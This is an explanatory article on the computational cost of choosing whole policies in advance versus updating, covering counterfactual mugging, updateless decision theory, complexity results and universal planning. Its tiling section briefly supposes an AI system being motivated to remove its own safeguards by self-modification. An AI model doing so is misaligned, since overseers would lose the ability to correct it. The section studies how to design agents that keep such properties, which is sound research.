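# The Computational Cost of Choosing a Whole Policy in Advance

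## What a policy is and how many there are

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent will do in every situation it might meet. A chess player who wrote out a reply to every possible sequence of an opponent's moves would have a policy, while one who waits for each move before thinking plans during the game. Choosing a whole policy in advance can bring better results when others respond to what the agent would have done in other situations, as when a rival decides whether to make a threat by predicting how the agent would answer it. It can also take far more computation, because the number of possible policies grows so fast that no computer could list them all for a problem of even ten steps.

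Theorists disagree about what an agent with limited computing power should do about this. Some keep the policy that is best in advance as the standard and want the agent to come as close to it as it can. Others want the agent to update on what it sees and plan only from there. Intermediate proposals have the agent commit early to a coarse plan, a rule or a disposition and work out the details later. Much of the dispute depends on how large the search for a policy is and when an agent can avoid it.

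### The setting

Suppose an agent acts over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. At each step it takes one of a finite set of actions and then receives one of a finite set of observations. At the end it has earned some utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. A history is the sequence of observations the agent has received so far, which is empty before the first observation. A policy, also called an input-output map, assigns an action to every possible history. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a mathematical paper on when agents would choose to keep their own way of deciding, treats a policy as a set of "policy-points", each of which pairs one observation with one action. It counts the agent's memory as part of the observation, so the two definitions are equivalent.

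The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it observes anything. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility under the prior, calculated by multiplying the utility of each way events could unfold under the policy by its prior probability and adding up the results. An agent that chooses updatefully conditions on what it has observed and chooses whatever is best from there. An agent that chooses updatelessly follows the policy with the highest ex ante value, whatever it has observed.

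The usual formal model for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world has a state that changes over time, partly in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that the best action typically depends on the entire history. A doctor, for example, may interpret today's test differently because of last month's. The paper also notes that some deterministic policy, one that never randomizes, always attains the highest possible value. This is because the value of a randomized policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic ones, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Randomized policies can therefore be left out of the count without lowering the maximum.

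### Counting

Suppose an agent acts three times, with two possible actions and two possible observations per step. It acts first before observing anything, then after one of two observations, and then after one of four sequences of two observations. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, draw this case as a tree with an action at each of seven nodes and an observation on each branch. A policy assigns one of two actions to each node, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies.

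With ten steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 decision points and 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. In general, with A actions, O observations (at least two) and k steps, there are (O^k − 1)/(O − 1) decision points, and the number of policies is A raised to that power. Aras and colleagues call the number of policies doubly exponential in the horizon. In the two-by-two example, each extra step doubles the number of decision points and adds one, so it squares the number of policies and doubles the result.

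Writing down one policy takes much less space than listing them all. In the two-by-two example, a ten-step policy fits in 1,023 bits. But the space needed grows exponentially with the horizon. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives the bound as 2^O(k) for horizon k, and a fifty-step policy in the example needs a table of about 10^15 entries.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) uses a longer record that includes the agent's own actions as well as its observations. This gives (A × O)^t possible records at step t and, by the same arithmetic, 349,525 records over ten steps. An agent following a known deterministic policy can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so it does not need the longer record to act, but the longer record matters for computing which policy is best.

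### Building the best policy branch by branch

The figure 2^1023 can be misleading, because in many problems an agent doesn't have to search the whole list of policies. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in either weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain. Of the four possible policies, always carrying is worth 6 on average, never carrying 5, carrying only in rain 8, and carrying only in sunshine 3. An agent could compare all four and pick the best. It could instead look out of the window and choose the better action for the weather it sees, which gives 6 in rain and 10 in sunshine, or 8 on average. That matches the best policy, and the agent never has to consider the weather it doesn't see.

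The agreement is general under a condition. Let x be what the agent observes, with prior probability p(x), let y be an action, and let f(x, y) be the resulting utility. A policy is then a function g that assigns an action g(x) to each x. Writing E for the expected value over x, the identity is

E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))]

On the left-hand side, the agent observes x and then picks the best action for it. On the right-hand side, the agent picks the whole function g before it observes anything. To prove the identity, take any g. For each x, f(x, g(x)) is at most max_y f(x, y), because g(x) is one of the available actions. Multiplying by p(x) and summing over x shows that no g can do better than the left-hand side. Now let b be a function that assigns to each x a best action for that x. Its expected utility equals the left-hand side, so the two sides are equal.

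The proof assumes that the probabilities p(x) are the same for every g, and that the utility after observing x depends on g only through g(x), the action the agent takes there. If what the agent would do after one observation can change the probability of another observation, or the payoff that follows it, then improving one term of the sum may lower another, and the proof fails.

Researchers in optimization under uncertainty call this result the interchangeability principle. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) proves a version in which equality holds if the class of permitted functions is "decomposable". Roughly, this means that using one permitted function on some of the observations and another on the rest gives a function that is also permitted. An agent that must follow one simple rule across many situations does not have that freedom, so for it the left-hand side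 may exceed the right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates a textbook theorem that a function is best overall exactly when it is best at almost every point. The word "almost" allows a policy to have the highest ex ante value and still prescribe something foolish at a history to which the prior gives probability zero.

Over several steps the same reasoning gives backward induction, also known as dynamic programming. Write V(h) for the best value attainable from history h onward, r(h, a) for the immediate utility of action a there, and P(o | h, a) for the chance of seeing o next. Then

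V(h) = max_a [ r(h, a) + Σ_o P(o | h, a) V(h, o) ]

where (h, o) is the history h with o added to it. In the ten-step example the calculation starts at the 512 histories of the last step, compares two actions at each, and records the better value. It then moves to the 256 histories of the step before, where the recorded values show what each action leads to, and so on back to the start. It visits 1,023 points, compares two actions at each, and ends with a policy that no other of the 2^1023 can beat.

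That figure assumes that earlier actions affect later chances and payoffs only through what the agent observes. This is sometimes false. For example, a robot may see the same blank wall whether it turned left or right, even though the turn changes what lies ahead. The calculation must then treat the two cases separately, and the ten-step tree has the 349,525 points of the longer record. This takes much more work, but still far less than searching through 2^1023 policies.

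Updating reduces the work further. An agent that has received three observations and has seven actions left needs to solve only the part of the tree below its own history, which has 127 points in the two-by-two example. It can ignore the other branches because what it would have done there doesn't affect its prospects here. The saving is smallest at the start, since an agent choosing its first action has to look ahead through the whole tree if that action influences what comes later. The saving is largest when actions have no later consequences. The agent then makes ten comparisons, one at each point it passes through, and gets the same reward as it would from the policy with 1,023 entries.

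### Where the two ways part

The standard example of a problem in which the condition fails is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's online post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly and always tells the truth. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The coin has landed heads.

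Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth zero. An agent that updates on heads compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses. Nesov's original stakes were $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 in advance. He stipulated that the agent hears of the deal only after the toss, so it cannot bind itself beforehand with a contract. He granted that handing over the money looks absurd once the coin has landed heads.

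The identity fails here because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. Solving each branch separately gives "refuse" on heads and leaves nothing to decide on tails, so the resulting policy is worth zero. If the arrival of the $100 counts as an observation, its prior chance is one half for an agent that would pay and zero for an agent that would not, so the chance of an observation on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.

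Thinking in terms of policies is not enough to make an agent pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the agent must choose a decision rule and must also stop conditioning on its observations. An agent that compares whole policies after it has taken in the news of heads still refuses, since in the only world it now considers every policy of paying loses $10. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, takes both steps and pays. (Its version 1.0 picks the single response with the best ex ante value, and version 1.1 picks the whole policy.)

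*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a general reason for preferring policies. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, because doing so is one of the available policies, but an agent that conditions cannot always act as a policy-selecting agent would. This argument concerns ex ante value and leaves out the computation needed to select a policy. In counterfactual mugging, that computation is trivial because there are only two policies to compare. For agents in general, Demski and colleagues think it "not feasible" to select every policy-point in one big computation.

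Another response is that the two calculations do not conflict, because one finds the best policy and the other finds the best act. Demski argues against this in a later essay, *coherent care*. He judges a decision method by how well it does when placed in the problem, and by that test accepting the deal is better. He also concedes a drawback. An updateful agent needs only its present beliefs, whereas an updateless agent also needs its prior, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior would be. The choice of prior can reverse the result. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that rewards people who would have refused Omega. If that reward is also $100, paying remains the better policy only while the prior chance of meeting the second predictor instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31 percent.

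### What the complexity classes mean

The number of policies measures how long a naive search would take. To study whether better methods exist, computational complexity theorists classify problems by the time or memory that the best possible algorithm needs. They define a problem as an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions of the same form. For planning, the question is whether any policy has a value at or above a given threshold. Theorists measure time and memory against the length of the problem's description, which for planning is a set of tables of states, actions, observations and probabilities. These tables can be far smaller than the tree they generate. Backward induction takes time proportional to the size of the tree, which can be exponential in the size of the tables.

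The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Researchers usually take P to be the class of feasible problems. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but is easy to check once finished. A problem is NP-hard if one can efficiently translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

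PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, a program can find the best ex ante value for a POMDP by searching the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a few running totals. This search uses little memory but takes exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), showed that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. When the agent sees the full state, dynamic programming solves the finite-horizon problem in polynomial time.

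NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its problems have proofs of "yes" that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, such as a full policy table for each member of a team. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a team whose members see different things is NEXP-complete. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in NEXP. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, though most complexity theorists believe that it does. But P is known to differ from NEXP, so no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, as Bernstein, Givan and colleagues stress in a longer version of the team paper.

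All of these are worst-case results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's worst-case time as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. A proof that a planning problem is PSPACE-complete therefore concerns methods that must handle every instance, including those designed to be hard. An agent's particular problem may be easy, but the results are still informative. The notes to the same entry report a common observation that worst-case complexity is often a more reliable guide to difficulty than average-case complexity, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions.

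## The case for choosing the whole policy at once

Some theorists hold that an agent should follow the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, however hard that policy is to find. Wei Dai set out the first version of this view on the online forum LessWrong in August 2009, five months after Vladimir Nesov posted the counterfactual mugging problem there. As Demski and colleagues put it informally, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do if it had thought of its present situation beforehand. An agent that always does this doesn't need contracts, because it already acts as they would require.

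*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces this idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated choosing among global policies in 1994. It gives the example of a blackmailer who can predict an agent's behavior from its source code. The blackmailer has a virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, and the agent can stop the virus by paying him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that starts reasoning once the virus is out will pay, because paying costs less than the damage. The blackmailer predicts this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, he predicts that too and doesn't release it.

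### One response at a time

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output Y. If S returns Y when given X, every process that runs S on X also gets Y, including a predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent works out the consequences of each possible output in all the possible worlds it cares about, keeps their prior weights, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

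Demski and colleagues write this rule, which Dai later called UDT 1.0, as

π*(o) = argmax_a E[u | π*(o) = a]

Here π* is the agent's own policy, o is what it has observed, u is its utility, E is the expected value under the prior, and argmax_a picks the action a that makes the expression largest. The formula conditions on the statement "when I observe o, I do a" but not on o having happened, which is why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

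Dai also showed that such an agent gives the same answers as ordinary learning where ordinary learning is right. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The agent chooses the outputs with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Its answer after one red ball affects the score only in orders that begin with red. In those orders the second ball is red four times out of nine, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as a person would give after updating on the first ball.

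One commenter on Dai's post imagined that the agent's creator had enough time and computing power to write a giant lookup table with the best output for every possible input. The right output is then the table's entry for the input the agent has received. The table specifies a whole policy, whereas Dai's formula fills in one entry at a time. Dai had assumed that the two methods give the same result.

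### Numbered copies

In February 2010 Dai reported a counterexample. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1 has to consider what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

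Dai's remedy was to have the agent put its observation aside, compare all the mappings from observations to actions, and only then look up the entry for what it has observed. This is UDT 1.1:

π* = argmax_π E[u | π* = π]

The maximization now runs over whole policies π, of which the example has four. Two of them give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $10 to each copy. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, say by choosing the policy that gives A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Each copy then looks up its own letter. McAllister notes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that this calculation does not depend on any input. An agent that remembers the chosen policy never has to calculate an expected utility again.

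The counterexample does not prove that every UDT 1.0 agent fails, because Dai left the job of estimating the consequences of the agent's outputs to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". One could build an intuition that leads copy 1 to expect copy 2 to choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 to expect copy 1 to choose A. Each copy would then have a clear reason to choose the right letter. But whoever built that intuition would already have worked out the best joint policy, which a decision theory is supposed to let the agent find for itself.

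### A team of selves

Demski and colleagues use a problem with a better and a worse way to coordinate. An agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. It knows these payoffs throughout.

The agent observes which try it is on, so UDT 1.0 evaluates the two presses separately. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability q that the other press is red, regardless of the current press. Green is then worth 10(1 − q) dollars and red is worth 5q, so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so the agent presses red on both tries and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and chooses green on both tries, which is worth $10. UDT 1.0 would do the same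 if the agent could not tell the two tries apart, because one choice would determine both presses.

Experience would not correct the agent that presses red, since its other press really is red. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report on decisions by copies of the same agent, calls beliefs about how agents' decisions are related "self-confirming linkings" if they are true whenever the agents hold them. An agent that believed its two presses always matched would compare $10 with $5 and press green twice, and its belief would also be true. With Dai's numbered copies, the same belief leaves the copies with nothing. Each copy thinks both letters are worth nothing, both choose the same letter, and the belief again proves true. So no single assumption about how an agent's choices are related works in every problem.

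One can think of the agent as a team made up of its selves in different situations. They share one utility function, but each controls only the response in its own situation. Dai (2002), in a mailing-list message titled *SSA and game theory*, had already argued that even copies of one person with the same preferences need game theory, because their decisions interact. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a later LessWrong post, uses the phrase "You're all your copies at once" to describe the attitude that Dai's theory requires.

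A team is in equilibrium when no member can raise the shared utility by changing only its own response. The best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because if one member could improve on it alone, the result would be a better joint policy. But an equilibrium may not be the best policy. Red on both tries is an equilibrium, since switching only one try to green lowers the payoff from $5 to nothing. An agent that faced ten separate button problems and added up the winnings would have 2^10 = 1,024 equilibria of this kind, only one of which would be the best policy.

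Choosing the whole policy can also help when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies of an agent which of two buttons to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each copy wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But an agent that acts only on what it can prove about the response it is choosing cannot prove how much it will win by obeying an instruction to press button 1, because the payoff also depends on what it would do if told to press button 2. An agent that evaluates whole mappings from instructions to buttons can prove that always obeying wins $500.

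### Whether a lone agent needs the fix

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a close relative of Dai's theory. They hold that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies rather than actions, but they leave it out of the paper because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

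Critics on LessWrong responded with cases in which one agent acts once. In the simplest, the agent wakes in a red or a blue room and chooses between two buttons. A predictor pays it $100 if it would have chosen a different button in the other room. The payoffs have the same structure as in Dai's problem of the numbered copies, though there is no second copy.

Another case has numbers that show how an agent can get stuck. The agent will learn whether some quantity O is 0 or 1, and then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor who knows the agent's source code but not O estimates the probability of action 1 in each case. Call these estimates p0 and p1. The agent's utility is

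p0 − 100(p0 − p1)²

Taking action 1 in both cases is worth 1, the most the agent can get. Suppose it is disposed to take action 0 in both, which is worth 0. Changing only its response to O = 0 would give −99, and changing only its response to O = 1 would give −100, so an agent that reviews one response at a time stays where it is. (An agent that can randomize gets out slowly. It gains a little by raising p0 to 0.005, then by raising p1 to match, and needs about 200 such rounds to reach the best policy.)

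Soares agreed in the discussion that the footnote was wrong as stated, but kept the weaker claim that choosing a whole policy matters only in problems one can recast as several agents who must coordinate before any of them observes anything. The predictor's problem fits if the self that sees 0 and the self that sees 1 count as two agents. The weaker claim seems right, but it is nearly true by definition, because UDT 1.0 goes wrong where how good one response is depends on another, and selves whose responses interact in this way are agents who must coordinate.

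Soares also remarked that much of what he had once credited to policy selection comes from not updating. This is true of the blackmailer's virus and counterfactual mugging, where the agent has only one response to choose and so the two versions of UDT agree. These best-known examples therefore support updateless choice in general, and the case for the whole-policy version rests on problems where an agent's different selves must coordinate.

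### Stability

Updateless theorists also argue that the usual decision theories sometimes recommend their own replacement, an argument that does not depend on any one puzzle. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that counterfactual mugging is one case, since an agent following the usual theories would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that considers only what its act will cause. The agent is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it will do so in order to cooperate. If it can rewrite itself only afterward, it does not, and it defects, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

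Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Their interest comes partly from AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system is motivated to remove it. In their model, some actions rewrite the agent's responses to other observations. Each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits instead of actually doing it. One can therefore remove self-modification from any policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing the responses it would have forced directly into the policy. They call the result the effective policy.

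Policy Fairness is the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows from this assumption. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification and is among the policies the agent compares. By fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent may be indifferent to modifying itself but never strictly prefers to.

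Any theorem of this kind needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Policy Fairness allows an environment to penalize an agent for walking east, but not for running on one type of processor rather than another. This is a strong assumption for an agent with limited computing power. If thinking takes time or energy, an agent may gain by replacing a slow procedure with a stored answer, even if the two behave identically, and Policy Fairness rules out that gain.

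Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for a different reason. A single maximization chooses every response, so there is no later decision-maker for an earlier one to trust. They want a result that meets what they call the Vingean Principle, that an agent must be able to trust a later one without predicting what it will do. The principle comes from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. UDT 1.0 looks more promising for meeting it, because it considers each response while still uncertain about the others.

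UDT 1.0 also needs an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged on its own, is at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. Given fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one at some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying action. That response modifies nothing, so this contradicts the strict preference.

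The button problem violates Policy Coordination. Pressing green on both tries is the better policy, but at q = 0.9 the agent judges green worse than red at each press. If it could press green on the first try and make itself press green again on the second, it would expect $10 instead of $4.50, so it would want to modify itself. The paper calls the assumption behind this trust "bold and unjustifiable".

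They also prove a theorem that relies more on the agent's reasoning about itself. Each self-modifying action may now change only the agent's response to one other observation, and may not force a further self-modification. Fairness applies to single actions. The agent is certain that all its responses come from the UDT 1.0 formula, though it need not know what they will be. It is also certain that the action that looks best at the other observation when judged alone belongs to the best pair of actions. And it expects at least as much from whatever a best-pair calculation would choose there as from the best pair it could name now. Forcing a particular later response is then worth no more than the best pair, and the agent already expects that much if it leaves the response to its later self, so it gains nothing by forcing it.

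This meets the Vingean Principle, but the assumptions remain strong. Assuming certainty about the best pair still excludes the button problem. The paper compares the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this assumption with a weaker one, which lets the agent's estimate fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

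### Agents that have not finished thinking

Later in their paper, Demski and colleagues consider agents that are uncertain about the results of calculations they have not done. They start from logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The early probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has had little time to think. If the agent did whatever its earliest self would have committed to, it would be acting on nearly arbitrary judgements. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to behave as if it had updated wherever this is an advantage.

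They show that UDT 1.1 already does so with ordinary evidence, using a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some demonstration tosses. Suppose that on tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from the tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. But if Omega pays out according to how likely the agent was to hand over the money across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the tosses, so UDT 1.1 uses the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning depends on it.

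The general condition is looser than the one that lets an agent build the best policy branch by branch. It requires only that the agent's response in one branch have a negligible effect on the others. So UDT 1.1 needs the extra computation only where the effect is not negligible, provided the agent can identify those cases.

Demski and colleagues have not yet extended this to uncertainty about calculations. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even when it observes nothing new, so they replace the observation with the agent's full list of beliefs. A policy then assigns an action to every possible state of belief, which makes the table far larger. This is also technically difficult, because a statement describing all the agent's current probabilities is longer than any statement to which it has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long statements that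 would let the agent treat its changes of mind as ordinary updates. Demski and colleagues consider these rules incomplete, because an agent could follow them and still be certain that its beliefs will never change. Demski has more recently made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. According to his mentor profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he now studies when one updating agent should trust another.

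Demski and colleagues concede that nobody could build a powerful agent using UDT 1.1, so they don't offer it as a design. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a situation, so they focus mostly on UDT 1.0, even though it can settle on red.

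## The case for updating and planning from where you are

Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, made a similar concession about his own standard. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) treats the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. In Savage's example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelet. He must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. "Break into bowl" does not fully describe an option, because if the egg spoils the omelet, he must also decide what to eat instead. The full options are plans such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

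Savage sums up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with the one about crossing bridges when you come to them. Taken to its limit, the first proverb would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of his life, down to the smallest detail. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody can do anything remotely like it, even when planning a picnic. He thinks people should look ahead as long as it doesn't take too much time or other resources, and that there are countless decisions they can't practically work out unless they happen to face them.

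Savage still keeps "look before you leap" as the subject of his theory. For him, crossing a bridge when you come to it means confining your attention to a world small enough to survey completely, then looking before you leap within it. He could not state rules for choosing these small worlds and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians ignore the restriction to small worlds and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

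Savage also shows when the two proverbs lead to the same choice. Suppose a person will learn whether an event B has happened and then choose between two acts, f and g. He can plan to do f in either case, g in either case, f if B happens and g if it doesn't, or g if B happens and f if it doesn't. Savage proves that if a best plan prescribes g on B, then the person, considering B alone, finds g at least as good as f. The proof assumes that what he chooses if B happens doesn't affect what he gets if it doesn't. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, because refusing to pay on heads takes away the $100 on tails.

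### Two modes of analysis

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a textbook first published in the 1960s, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) distinguish two modes of analysis that correspond to this contrast, the normal form and the extensive form. In both, a statistician chooses an experiment e, sees a result z and then chooses an act a. The utility u depends on e, z, a and an unknown state of the world, θ.

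In the normal form, the statistician lists every decision rule d, a function that assigns an act to each possible result, and picks the rule with the highest expected utility under the prior. In the extensive form, the statistician starts from the end. For each result, he updates on it and finds the best act. He then averages these best values over the possible results. For a given experiment the two calculations give the same number:

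max_d E[u(e, z, d(z), θ)] = E_z[ max_a E[u(e, z, a, θ) | z] ]

This is the branch-by-branch identity again, and it holds because the statistician's rule has no influence on the state or on the result.

The extensive form can take far less computation than the normal form. Suppose a test on a shipment of parts has twenty possible results, and the buyer can accept the shipment, reject it or sort it by hand. In the normal form, the buyer compares 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. In the extensive form, the buyer calculates 60 expected utilities, three for each result, or only three if the result is already in. To decide whether the test is worth paying for, however, the buyer has to consider all twenty results. Raiffa and Schlaifer use the extensive form in the next part of their book.

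### A response for every situation

Researchers in artificial intelligence had the same argument about robots. A classical planner produces a sequence of actions from the present state to a goal, and the sequence may be useless if something unexpected happens on the way. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a "universal plan" that represents all the classical plans at once. A planning program builds it beforehand, and the robot then reacts to each situation with the action the plan assigns. A universal plan is therefore a policy for an agent whose current sensor readings contain everything it needs to know.

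Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that a plan giving an action for every possible situation would usually be too big to store. He considered only the size of the electronic circuit needed to store the plan, not the time needed to work it out. He assumed that the robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits of a given size.

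There are 2^n combinations of readings. If the robot has a primitive actions and can take any combination of them at once, it has 2^a possible responses to each. A plan picks one response for every combination of readings, so the number of plans is

(2^a)^(2^n)

A circuit consists of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. Two binary inputs can arrive in four combinations, and a gate may output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. The circuit also has 2g + a places where a signal must arrive: two at every gate and one at each of the a devices that carry out the actions. The signal at each place comes from one of the g gates or one of the n sensors. So the number of circuits with g gates is at most

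16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Each circuit carries out at most one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

4g + (2g + a) × log₂(g + n) ≥ a × 2^n

The left side grows only a little faster than g, so g has to grow almost as fast as 2^n. With one action, 20 sensors require about 31,000 gates, 40 sensors about 15 billion, and 60 sensors about 10^16. (Circuits with fewer gates are too few to affect the count.) Nearly all plans need close to this many gates. With 20 sensors, circuits with a tenth fewer gates can carry out fewer than one plan in 2^100,000.

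The result applies to policies on histories, since a history of fifty binary observations is equivalent to fifty sensor readings. Ginsberg also pointed out that rounding off the actions does not help much. Even with only one action, where the circuit just determines whether the robot acts, it still needs on the order of 2^n gates.

Ginsberg thought real problems were often as irregular as the count suggests. Schoppers had imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them over. Ginsberg replied that after the baby moved the first block twice, he would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice might depend on where the baby was and whose baby it was. He concluded that an agent must look, then think, and only then leap. He did not object to planning in advance for all reasonably likely contingencies, provided the agent could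 plan again when something else happened.

Ginsberg saw that his argument might also count against planning programs, since a computer running one is a collection of gates. He answered that people solve problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might do the same. The counting argument does apply to programs, because fewer than 2^L of them are shorter than L bits. Most policies therefore have no short program that carries them out, however long it runs. An agent that plans as it goes can follow only policies with a short description, just like an agent with a small circuit. Any advantage of planning as you go must come from the time a short program can spend on the current case.

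### The replies

Ginsberg's counting argument does not depend on the inputs being sensor readings or the outputs being actions. Chapman objected in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that it would also show that vision is impossible, because vision would take computation exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. Systems can also remember some of what they have done, which Ginsberg's definition leaves out.

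Chapman illustrated this with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Ginsberg had cited the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. The program places one marker at the bottom of the stack to be copied, a second on a block with the same letter, and a third at the top of the pile on that block. It moves the pile to the table one block at a time, puts the matching block in place, moves the first marker up and repeats. Its decision circuit has only 152 gates because it detects whether any blocks remain in the pile without identifying them.

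Ginsberg had already noted, of a similar solution by Nils Nilsson, that such sensors may do much of the computation. Chapman answered that all but one of Blockhead's visual operations are useful in any domain and that human vision probably has them too. But he hadn't built the visual system. Blockhead reads the blocks' positions directly from a database, so the count of 152 gates leaves out vision. Chapman also considered classical planning so computationally demanding, and purely reactive systems so short-sighted, that combining them would be useless.

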